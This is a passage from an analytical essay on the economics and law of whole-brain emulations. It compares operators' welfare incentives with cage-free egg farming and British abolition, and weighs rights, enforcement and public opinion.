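Operators also need people who are willing to be scanned. Someone who expects an operator to abuse her copies can refuse or go to a rival, and her bargaining position is strongest before the scan, when the operator has nothing to copy. In a footnote, Chomanski suggests that if a person survives as her emulation, she could hire an agency before the scan to protect her afterwards.

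A reputation for treating emulations well could be worth a lot to an operator. Suppose the best available lawyer refuses to be scanned, and the operator has to scan one who gets 5 per cent less done. If each copy's work is worth about $5,256 a year, a million copies of the second lawyer would bring in about $263 million less a year. An operator might treat its existing emulations well to avoid that loss, especially if talented people could talk to them before deciding whether to be scanned.

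But the operator needs only one good volunteer, who may be badly informed or may not care what happens to her copies. Scanning also destroys the brain, so many volunteers may be people who are about to die and would accept poor terms for a chance to continue. After the scan, the operator can keep copying and retraining that mind for decades without asking anyone else. A volunteer who wants lasting protection therefore needs a contract that also binds whoever holds the snapshot later.

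### A 3 per cent cost and a 2 per cent margin

In a hypothetical trade, emulations cannot leave and customers see only the finished work. Running an emulation costs the operator 60 cents an hour, and customers pay 61.2 cents, a margin of 2 per cent over cost. A welfare measure, such as a little more rest, would add 3 per cent to costs, or 1.8 cents an hour. The last column is for the case where customers buy as much at the higher price.

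| | No operator adopts it | One operator adopts it | All operators adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | 61.2 cents | 61.2 cents | 63.0 cents |
| Cost per hour | 60.0 cents | 61.8 cents | 61.8 cents |
| Profit per emulation per year | $105 | −$53 | $105 |

An operator that adopts the measure alone loses money on every emulation, even if it wants to treat them well. If every operator adopts it, the price rises by about 3 per cent and profits are unchanged. But each operator would then profit by quietly dropping the measure while the others kept it.

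The measure would pay for itself for a single operator if it raised output by about 3 per cent, or if customers knew which emulations were well treated and were willing to pay about 3 per cent more for their work.

### How hens came to live in cages

Egg farming is a good test because hens cannot leave and shoppers rarely see them. Margins can be even thinner than in the example. Humane Society International (2024) surveyed producers in Latin America and Asia and found that many, particularly in Asia, were making no profit.

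American farmers adopted cages for hens to make their work more efficient, not out of cruelty. As flocks grew from a few birds to hundreds, feeding them, cleaning up and collecting eggs took more labour. By the 1960s, caged hens laid most of the eggs in American grocery shops, according to Purdue Extension's *Cage-free Egg Production*. United Egg Producers, the industry's trade body, also credits cages with better sanitation, fewer attacks by aggressive hens and better survival in its *Evolution of U.S. Egg Farming*. Automation lowered costs to consumers, according to the American Egg Board's *History Of Commercial Egg Production*. United Egg Producers sets a minimum of 67 square inches per hen, which Investigate Midwest describes as smaller than a sheet of printer paper and too little for a hen to open her wings.

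Matthews and Sumner (2015), in *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production*, compared three kinds of housing on one commercial farm over two flocks. The "enriched" cages gave each hen nearly half as much space again as ordinary cages, along with perches and nests. In the aviary, hens could move around the building. Costs are in cents per dozen eggs:

| | Ordinary cages | Enriched cages | Cage-free aviary |
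|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 42.5 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Young hens | 14.8 | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| Labour | 1.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Buildings, equipment and land | 5.8 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| Total, including small items | 67.0 | 75.6 | 91.3 |
| Hens that died | 4.8% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Eggs from the aviary cost 36 per cent more to produce than eggs from ordinary cages, a difference of 24 cents a dozen. These figures come from only one farm and depend partly on an assumed 10 per cent a year for interest and depreciation. At 5 per cent, the difference falls to 19 cents.

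Hens died almost three times as often in the aviary as in cages. Dead hens cost farmers money, so competition gave farmers a reason to keep hens alive, which cages helped them do. Cages also kept hens from opening their wings, but this cost farmers nothing as long as the hens kept laying. An operator could likewise protect its emulations from breakdowns while depriving them of anything that does not affect output.

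Farmers who switched also had trouble earning back the extra cost. Trejo-Pech and Thompson estimated in *Discounted cash flow valuation of conventional and cage-free production investments* that cage-free production would return 5.6 to 8.0 per cent, below the 9.4 per cent investors would want. American producers expected cage-free eggs to raise revenue by 8 per cent but costs by at least 8 to 19 per cent, according to Informa Markets' *Study from academia, egg producers and FMI examines lack of consumer demand*.

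### What Californians voted for and what they bought

In 2008, 63 per cent of Californian voters supported a ban on small cages, though Lusk points out in *Why Don't People Vote Like They Shop* that 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs Californians bought then came from those cages. Ten years later, 61 per cent voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. In *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) matched that vote to shop records and found that only 15 per cent of the eggs sold in 2018 were cage-free.

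Shoppers who turned down cage-free eggs, however, were being asked to pay much more than the extra farm cost of about 2 cents an egg. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 a dozen more in the shops, or about 11 cents an egg. For someone who eats 300 eggs a year, the higher price adds $34, while the extra farm cost is about $6. Barter (2025), writing for the campaign group The Humane League, blames retailers' markups, though some of the difference may be the cost of packing and selling a less common product. Either way, competition between shops had not brought the extra price down to the farmer's extra cost.

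Vukina and colleagues explain the gap between votes and purchases as a problem of public goods. In their model, a shopper would pay up to *λ* to prevent the production of one dozen caged eggs. If cage-free eggs cost *d* more, she buys them only if *λ* is at least *d*. A ban costs her the same *d*, but it also changes what *N* other shoppers buy, so she votes for it if

*λ* × (1 + *N*) ≥ *d*.

Someone with a *λ* of 10 cents will not pay $1.37 more for a dozen cage-free eggs. But if twenty other people each buy a dozen caged eggs too, a ban covering all 21 purchases is worth $2.10 to her. That is more than the $1.37 it costs her, so she votes for it. By the same reasoning, a customer might refuse to pay extra to improve life for one emulated lawyer and still vote for a law that would improve it for a million.

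The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Across nearly 19,000 voting precincts, the gap was larger where cage-free eggs cost more. The model predicts this, but so would almost any explanation, because people buy less of something when it costs more. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) had people buy real snacks and then vote on whether to ban those containing eggs from caged hens. Their results did not support the public-good explanation.

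The experiment also suggests that information would not be enough. Lusk's *Why Don't We Vote Like We Shop* reports that even when people clearly understood which snacks contained which eggs, the vote for a ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases. Caputo (2023) found that 55 per cent of American consumers choose eggs mainly by price and do not distinguish between caged and cage-free. A label certifying that an operator treats its emulations well would probably influence some buyers, but many would still choose the cheapest operator.

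### What changed when states banned the eggs

In January 2010, specialty eggs of all kinds made up 3.8 per cent of the American market for shell eggs (Bovay and Sumner 2013). The cage-free share of the national flock was 12.9 per cent in 2017 and 24 per cent at the end of 2021 (Informa Markets, *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*). By May 2026 it was about 48 per cent (Iowa Egg Council, *Egg Industry Statistics*).

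Law explains part of this growth. California's ban came into force in January 2022 and led many farmers in other states to give up cages so they could sell there, according to Sentient Media's *Almost Half of All Eggs in the US Are Cage-Free*. But state sales bans cover only about a quarter of Americans, while nearly half of hens are now cage-free. Supermarkets, restaurants and food manufacturers had also promised to change their suppliers, though The Humane League accuses some companies of missing their own deadlines. These buyers are few, large and easy for campaigners to name, so unlike individual shoppers, they had reputations to protect.

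Michigan's egg producers came to support the state's ban on selling eggs from caged hens. The ban took effect at the start of 2025, after farmers had spent millions of dollars rebuilding their barns. When a federal judge dismissed the Trump administration's lawsuit against it in October 2026, the head of the state's poultry association said they were "very happy", according to Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026). Farmers who have paid for new barns would lose sales to cheaper eggs if the ban ended. Operators of emulated minds who had paid for a welfare measure would have the same reason to support a rule that made their rivals pay for it too.

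Cages became standard for hens more than forty years before California first voted against them. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience that delay as more than 40,000 years.

### Workers who can talk to customers

Unlike a hen, an emulated lawyer can describe how it is treated, and it may talk to clients all day. Clients could therefore learn about its treatment without a label or an inspector. The operator can make this harder by monitoring calls, or by ending any copy that complains and starting another from the snapshot. A client who hears that all is well can't easily tell whether the worker is contented or afraid to complain.

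In *Tool vs Companion Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares digital minds with animals. People treat some animals as food and others as pets, and he sees a similar division between digital minds that serve as tools and those that serve as companions. He says many people want to be free to treat the tools harshly. Someone who spends every evening with an emulated companion would probably notice if it became miserable, but someone who only receives invoices translated by an emulated mind is less likely to, much as a person buying eggs doesn't see how the hens are kept.

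Unlike a hen, an emulation can also bargain. It can tell its operator which change would help it work and ask for a trial. A resentful emulation can also do damage. In the earlier example, resentment cost the operator an expected $1 a day. The 3 per cent welfare measure costs 43 cents a day, so it is profitable even if it prevents only half of that loss.

Competition threatens an emulation's leisure more than its comfort, because virtual rooms are cheap, whereas space on a farm is expensive. The comparison with hens best fits emulations that work alone on tasks software can check, because they have the least opportunity to complain, bargain or do damage.

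### What it would take to leave

A threat to leave influences an operator only if the operator would lose something. To leave, an emulation needs ownership of its snapshot, the right to move it, somewhere else to run, and proof that no copy stays behind.

If the operator owns the snapshot, a rival that takes in the emulation is handling the operator's property. Sandberg proposed that emulations own their hardware, which would protect them from eviction. To be free to leave for a rival, an emulation would also have to own its saved states, because the operator could keep a snapshot on another machine.

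To move to another operator, an emulation needs its complete file, any keys that unlock it, and a format that other operators can run. If the file is 10^15 bits, as Hanson estimates, sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 28 hours. A week's notice, which sounds reasonable for a person, would feel like nineteen years to an emulation running a thousand times faster.

The emulation also has to pay for its new hardware, which costs $432 a month at 60 cents an hour. An emulation that can save only $5 a year would need more than eighty years to save enough for one month. A new employer could lend it the money, but the debt might make it hard to leave that employer. The right to move is worth very little if only one firm has suitable machines.

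The most difficult requirement is proving that no copy remains. Copying a file doesn't change the original, and nobody can search every disk an operator might have hidden. Engineers might build sealed hardware that encrypts the snapshot and releases it only to another sealed machine, but the emulation would have to trust whoever designed it. Without such assurance, an emulation could move to a better operator while a copy that remembers deciding to leave keeps working for the old one. An emulation couldn't escape by dying either if the operator can restart it.

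Because copying is cheap, an operator also loses less when an emulation actually leaves. If one of a million similar lawyers leaves, the operator can start another. To put pressure on the operator, the emulation would need the right to forbid new copies from its old snapshots, or the copies would have to leave together. They might well do so, since copies of one mind tend to react alike. An operator that could lose a million workers in a week would have a strong reason to improve their conditions.

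### Whether society would gain from free emulations

Exit could also make an economy more productive. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations do. Their main aim is to reduce the risk of conflict between AI and people. Windfall Trust's shorter essay *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that these rights would also raise output.

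According to the essay, unfree workers make less effort, invent less, often end up in the wrong jobs, and are not legally accountable for their actions. It cites a study estimating that the abolition of serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and total output by nearly 18 per cent. It also cites energy workers in East Germany, who were less than half as productive as those in West Germany, though central planning could explain much of that difference without any coercion of individual workers.

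The argument about invention applies well to emulations, because a worker who owns nothing does not benefit from revealing a better way to do its job. The argument about jobs, which Windfall Trust illustrates with an AI company that would not let its best system work for a competitor even if the system would be more useful there, applies less well. An operator can rent out one copy of an emulation and keep another, so it may refuse to rent one out only when the copy knows its secrets or would help a direct rival. But an unpaid emulation still has no wages to compare and may never learn that its skills are worth more in another trade.

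Higher output for society does not give an owner a reason to free anyone. Suppose an enslaved emulation produces work worth 100 a year and costs 60 to run, so its owner keeps 40. If freed, it would produce 118, in line with the Russian figure for total output, and pay its former owner 5 for hosting. Society would gain 18, but the owner would lose 35. According to the essay, unfree labour was often immensely profitable for owners, and their wealth helped such systems to last.

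The emulation could offer to buy its freedom. After running costs it would have 58 a year, so it could pay the owner 41 and keep 17, which would leave both better off. The deal would not work where competition between workers had already pushed wages down to running costs, because the emulation would have nothing to offer. It would also fail if the owner could collect the payments while secretly keeping a copy at work.

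## Law, enforcement and moral concern

A law could forbid people to keep secret copies of emulations, or to own emulations at all. It could also make operators pay for any harm they do to the minds they run. Such rules would make mistreatment less profitable, but most would also make it profitable to break them in secret.

io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Sandberg, describes what might happen if nobody prepared such rules. The law might regard an emulation as a non-person that others could edit, copy or erase. The article's writer proposed a list of rights for humanlike emulations, including rights not to be shut down, altered or experimented on against their will, and a right to decide whether to be copied. Some of these rights would cost an operator very little, while others would cost more than the emulation earns.

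### What each rule would change

A ban on ownership would let an emulation bargain for whatever it earns above its running cost. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) make the moral case in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that if one being deserves less consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why, and that only psychological and social differences are relevant. An emulation that thinks and feels as a person does would therefore deserve the same consideration as a person. They consider lowering such a mind's moral status because it is legally property about as odious as doing the same to human slaves.

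The ban would cost whoever paid for the scanning and training. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that the law may have to limit how freely a digital mind can sell the intellectual property it embodies, or nobody would invest in training. If the investor relied on the debt of 2 cents an hour from the earlier example, courts would have to decide which copies owed it. Sandberg asked in Live Science whether a contract applies to both copies after one of its parties is copied. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the law could hold every copy responsible for what any of them does, and that families of copies could insure themselves against the fines.

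Hanson also thought it might be "especially unwise" to treat emulations as property because slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled. Short people do not rise up and kill tall people, he wrote, partly because they live among them and have tall friends. Individual owners have little reason to follow this advice, because each keeps all the profit from its own slaves while everybody shares the risk of a revolt.

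A ban on ownership would not stop a hosting firm from switching off an emulation that cannot pay. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare this with parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old to save money for a boat, and who argue that they would never have had him if they had expected to pay until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that whoever creates a humanlike mind must support it or send it out into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life, and that someone who buys or adopts such a mind takes on similar duties.

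A right to continued running would put this duty into law. Running an emulation at 60 cents an hour costs $5,256 a year, so at 5 per cent interest an operator would need a fund of $105,120 to run it indefinitely. Operators would then create emulations only for long or very well-paid work, and would stop creating Bostrom's one-day workers, who cost $4.80 each to run. Someone who thinks ending a copy is killing it would welcome this change, but customers would pay more and most of those copies would never exist.

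Running a retired emulation more slowly would cost less. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson suggests retiring copies to a slow life of leisure instead of ending them. At a thousandth of normal speed, an emulation would cost about $5 a year if the cost fell in proportion to speed, or about $880 if it also used 10 cents' worth of memory an hour at any speed. Sandberg asked in his talk whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with the rest of society. Such a right would rule out retiring emulations at a slower speed.

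A right to archiving would cost much less, at $75 a year in the earlier example. Bostrom and Shulman propose something similar for the most advanced of today's AI systems. They would keep enough information to reconstruct each system later, spending perhaps 0.1 per cent of the budget on storage. For an emulation that runs all year, that is about $5, which would not pay for a $75 snapshot. They allow a cheaper method, in which the operator keeps the starting state and a record of everything that affected the system afterwards, so that someone could recompute the final state exactly. A thousand copies started from one snapshot would need only one full file and a thousand records.

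Recomputing a copy's final state means running its day again. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, restoring a copy from the record of a miserable day would make it suffer through that day a second time.

If emulations have a right to be archived, someone must pay for it even after the operator goes bankrupt. The operator would therefore pay into a reserve before starting a copy. A reserve of $1,500 costs $75 a year in lost interest, or 1.4 per cent of the cost of running an emulation that works all year. For a copy meant to last eight hours, the $1,500 is more than 300 times the running cost, so the law would have to let copies that have barely diverged share a reserve. The money must also stay in the reserve when a copy ends, because an operator who could reclaim it would have a financial incentive to delete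 the copy.

A reserve this small would do little to discourage cruelty. In the earlier model, harsh treatment was profitable whenever a ruined worker cost less than $250,000 to replace. If restarting a snapshot costs $5,000, gentle treatment would be equally profitable only if the operator also forfeited $245,000 for each ruined copy.

Limits on copying would make each mind harder to replace. Bostrom and Shulman want rules on reproduction partly because a firm that makes minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathy for them. They do not think consent is enough of a safeguard, since one unusually compliant person could be copied into "an enormous exploited underclass". Copying also disrupts any benefit the law gives equally to each individual. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a mind that splits into a million on 1 November, claims a million unemployment benefits, casts a million votes the next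 day and then merges back into one.

A strict limit on copies would make their work much more expensive. Suppose customers still spend $1 million an hour on contract work. Without a limit, 1.33 million emulated lawyers would work for 75 cents an hour. If the law allows only 100,000, the price rises to $10 an hour. Each lawyer then brings in $9.40 an hour more than its running cost, but customers get less than a tenth of the work they otherwise would, and more than 1.2 million copies that would have agreed to exist are never made. Hanson preferred to tax copies and give the proceeds to people whose wages had fallen. He acknowledged that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

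With a minimum wage of $1 an hour, the same market would support a million lawyers, each earning 40 cents an hour more than their running cost. They could afford four hours of leisure for every twenty of work, which costs 12 cents per hour worked in the earlier table. The minimum wage would therefore reduce neglect if the emulations receive the money and operators obey the law.

### What a hidden copy would earn

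Hanson argues in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that operators often would not obey the law. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, someone who copies it against its will into a secret computer gains $90 a year. Hanson's remedy is to let wages fall to near subsistence, so that a hidden slave earns its owner almost nothing. The post starts from a passage by the economist Paul Krugman that explains Russian serfdom much as Domar did.

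The same reasoning applies to any rule that raises the price of lawful work. The table shows the gain from one hidden copy that works 24 hours a day, costs 60 cents an hour to run and sells its work at the lawful price. It assumes that lawful operators pass the cost of each rule on to customers.

| Rule | Lawful price per hour | Gain per hidden copy per year |
|---|---|---|
| None, with wages 0.1% above running cost | 60.06 cents | $5 |
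| Reserve of $1,500 for archiving | 60.9 cents | $75 |
| Minimum wage of $1 | $1.00 | $3,504 |
| Fund to keep each copy running for good | $1.20 | $5,256 |
| Limit of 100,000 lawyers | $10.00 | $82,344 |

Hanson's warning is therefore a serious objection to a strict limit on copying, but a fairly weak one to an archiving reserve. His remedy also has a major drawback, because it protects emulations from secret slavery by keeping all of them poor. It would not remove the temptation completely either, because lawful prices have to cover training costs that a thief does not pay.

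To deter an operator who cares only about profit, a fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of getting caught, which could make it very large. Someone who evades the minimum wage with 1,000 hidden copies gains $3.5 million a year. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent a year, the fine must exceed $350 million. But an operator with only $50 million to lose would be no more deterred by that than by a $50 million fine. Hanson told io9 that enforcing a high minimum wage might take draconian measures.

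The chance of detection could well be that low. An emulation can suffer without leaving any physical evidence, and Hanson thought people might use cryptography to hide copying even under a world government. Thefts may also go unnoticed because copying an emulation leaves the original in place, whereas a kidnapped person would be missed.

Thieves would have motives besides cheap labour. Hanson told io9 that thieves could torture a stolen copy for its secrets, and that a believable threat to do so would give them power over the original. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. They also see a new motive for war, because an attacker who replaces a digital population and leaves the hardware intact can keep the country's output, which massacring a human population would destroy.

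Theft of emulations is the easiest abuse for a profit-seeking society to police, because owners and emulations share an interest in preventing it. Hanson expects competition between jurisdictions to favour rules that bring an economic advantage, such as intellectual property rules that encourage innovation. Police who searched computers for stolen minds would protect those minds as well as their owners' profits. But if the law covered only theft, they would have no reason to act when they found a lawful owner hurting its own emulations.

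### Inspectors, records and treaties

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest something like child protective services. To preserve privacy, an inspector could be a digital mind with full access to the machine. It would report whether it had found a crime and then erase its memory of everything else. If its code were public, anyone could check how it worked.

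Random inspections would catch large offenders in known data centres. If inspectors examine 1 per cent of machines, chosen at random, an operator with illegal copies on 1,000 of them has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection, while someone with a single illegal copy has a 99 per cent chance. Inspection would therefore do more to prevent a hidden workforce than to rescue one stolen mind from someone tormenting it in private. It would also miss any machine inspectors did not know about, and Bostrom and Shulman expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide.

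Tax inspectors could look for illegal use of emulations by comparing a firm's sales with its workforce. A firm that sells more legal work than its registered lawyers can produce would have to explain where the rest came from. But if ordinary AI can write contracts, the firm can say that a program did the extra work. Better AI would reduce the number of jobs for emulations while making the remaining illegal ones harder to detect.

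The law could also require machines to record whenever they start, copy, pause or delete a mind. In a tamper-evident record, each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the code in the next one. If the operator has to send the latest code to an outside body every hour, it cannot secretly rewrite older entries. The record could still be incomplete, because a copy run on an unregistered machine would not appear in it. Chip makers could build processors that cannot run a mind without recording it, though older processors would remain in use.

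A country that imposed these duties alone might lose business. Hanson told io9 that an emulation economy could double every month and would grow first in the few places that welcomed it, which "would soon dominate the world". If two economies start equal and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months, the faster one is 64 times as large after a year. Bostrom and Shulman likewise warn the most ethically concerned countries and companies against adopting rules so burdensome that they fall behind, and prefer joint action.

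A strict country's losses would depend on the rule. A reserve that adds 1.4 per cent to costs is unlikely to halve the country's growth, but a limit that raises the price of legal work from 75 cents to $10 would drive most of that work abroad. The country could ban imports from places with worse rules, as California did with eggs. To enforce the ban, it would have to find out how a foreign contract was written, which it could not tell from the finished contract.

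A treaty would reduce this pressure if the parties could trust each other to keep it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement. Two rival states could build one together in a way that both understand, but the more skilled state might hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Alternatively, the less skilled state could build the bot and the more skilled one could inspect it, if the less skilled state can build one that is capable enough.

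Hanson thought a ban on emulation would only delay it until some country went ahead. Computers would be cheaper by then, so the change would be more sudden and the first few people copied would have a bigger lead over everyone else. This is a good argument against banning emulation, but a much weaker one against a treaty that permits emulations and regulates their treatment.

### Whether voters would sympathise

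These rules need public support, and Caplan thinks there would be very little. His argument that emulations would be enslaved en masse starts from the premise that most people would not see them as human. At Econlib (2016), he predicts that people would treat them worse than other mammals and "closer to the way we treat videogame characters". He points to episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. A reader named Kenny replied that fiction is extremely weak evidence and asked whether people would really be so harsh to machines that can beg for their lives and contact their local representatives.

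The most recent poll supports Caplan. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,585 people in which 77 per cent of registered voters thought AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and about 12 per cent were unsure. Support for eligibility was higher among respondents aged 18 to 29, at 21 per cent, and among Black respondents, at 24 per cent. But the question was about AI in general, and many respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot. The published answers also include no option for protecting an AI from cruelty without making it a legal person.

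People are more generous when asked about AI that can feel. The Sentience Institute surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,232 Americans in late 2021. About 75 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48 per cent agreed that they belong in the moral circle, the group of beings whose interests matter morally. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the same series of surveys. Exact digital copies of human brains received the most moral concern of eleven kinds of AI, with an average score of 3.43.

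That ranking is the most direct evidence on Caplan's premise, and it goes against him because people distinguish a copied brain from other software. It does not show that they would give the copy a person's rights. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) notes in its review of earlier studies that people grant more moral consideration to AI with subjective experience than to AI generally, but that the increase is smaller than one might expect. Answers can also depend on who is surveyed. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between the answers of a nationally representative sample from 2024 and those of volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies.

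People can tell an interviewer that digital minds deserve respect without giving up any income or power. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, participants thought that people might resist civil rights for digital minds if they profit from the minds' subservience or fear losing power. They expected greater wealth and close personal relationships with digital minds to increase support for these rights. They also thought developers might train AI systems not to ask for rights, so the public would seldom hear such requests. An operator of emulations could get a similar result by copying people who rarely complain.

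Operators would also choose how their workers appear to the public. Schwitzgebel and Garza report that one of them, after seeing Honda's small walking robot ASIMO, was very reluctant to imagine shooting it, although they assume it feels nothing. People respond to eyes and lively movement, which are weak evidence of whether anyone is suffering. Schwitzgebel and Garza want designers to give each system an appearance that evokes the concern it deserves. An operator that profits from neglect has the opposite incentive, and could give a suffering emulated accountant the interface of an ordinary spreadsheet.

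### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Some American states have already passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and many other things, including land, plants and the weather. Neither law mentions brain emulations.

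A court would therefore have to decide whether an emulation is "artificial intelligence". The operator would argue that it is intelligent software running on a machine, which is how most people would understand the term. The emulation's lawyer could reply that its intelligence is a particular person's and that nobody designed it. Schwitzgebel and Garza illustrate the difficulty of drawing the boundary with a patient whose brain is gradually replaced by artificial parts that do the same work. No single operation would take away the patient's rights, yet the brain would end up entirely artificial.

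On the wording alone, the operator probably has the easier case, particularly in Idaho, where it could also argue that a computer is an inanimate object. Utah's list ends with a general exclusion for living things that are not human beings, so the emulation's lawyer could try to argue that her client is human. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would make that argument harder, because its definition of AI is broad enough to include software that simulates humanlike thinking by computation, which fairly describes an emulation. The bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, so an emulation there could not own its hardware or its snapshot.

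A state with such laws can still protect emulations. Dogs are not legal persons, but the law punishes people who torture them. An emulation without personhood could not protect itself by suing, signing a contract or hiring one of Chomanski's agencies, so it would depend on officials and on other people's sympathy.

### What Britain paid to end slavery

Enslaved people in Britain's sugar colonies were legally property. They too depended partly on the sympathy of distant voters and politicians, though they also resisted and rebelled. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Historians have long argued about whether Britain gave up a profitable business by doing so.

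Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies had been declining since the American Revolution, and that British manufacturers had come to see the planters' protected market as a burden. On this account, moral campaigners succeeded because slavery no longer suited British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that around 1807 the colonies were as important to British trade as ever and the slave trade was still thriving, so Parliament destroyed a valuable business when it abolished the trade. Drescher's evidence is strongest for 1807. By 1833 the planters were weaker, so Williams's explanation is more plausible for the end of slavery.

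Enslaved people were still valuable to their owners when the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833. Moral concern prevailed partly because taxpayers covered much of the owners' loss. Parliament paid the owners £20 million, or about £25 for each of some 800,000 enslaved people. The total was about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. The freed people received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

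A government could buy out the owners of emulations in the same way. In the earlier example, each trained lawyer brought in $175 a year above its running cost. At 5 per cent interest, that income is worth about $3,500, so buying out the owners of a million lawyers would cost $3.5 billion. Unlike a planter, however, an operator could double its holdings in the week before the law took effect, making another million copies to claim another $3.5 billion. The government would have to count the copies before announcing the payment, or pay for each original mind however many copies it had.

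Suppressing other countries' slave trade cost Britain much more. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, including naval patrols, lost trade and damage to the sugar colonies. The campaign is good evidence that a rich country can act against its economic interest for a long time. Kaufmann and Pape attribute it largely to a minority of religious reformers whose votes governments needed in Parliament. If they are right, emulations might obtain legal protection even if Caplan's premise is true of most people.

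Planters found other ways to control workers after emancipation. They recruited more than a million people from India, mostly on five-year contracts, before the system ended around 1917. Indentured workers earned wages and could leave when the contract expired, but courts could jail them for leaving early or missing work. Historians disagree about how far indenture resembled slavery. A ban on owning emulations could similarly leave operators in control of them if operators could still enforce long contracts, or demand repayment of a hardware loan before a worker may leave.

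Forced labour also survived after it became illegal. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, or about one person in 290. That is a far smaller share than in the slave societies of the past, so laws and changed attitudes have probably achieved much. In 2024 the organisation put the illegal profits at $236 billion a year, or nearly $10,000 for each victim in the private economy. The perpetrators have to house their victims and keep them away from neighbours and police. An emulated lawyer kept secretly in breach of a strict limit on copying would bring in about eight times as much and need only a computer.
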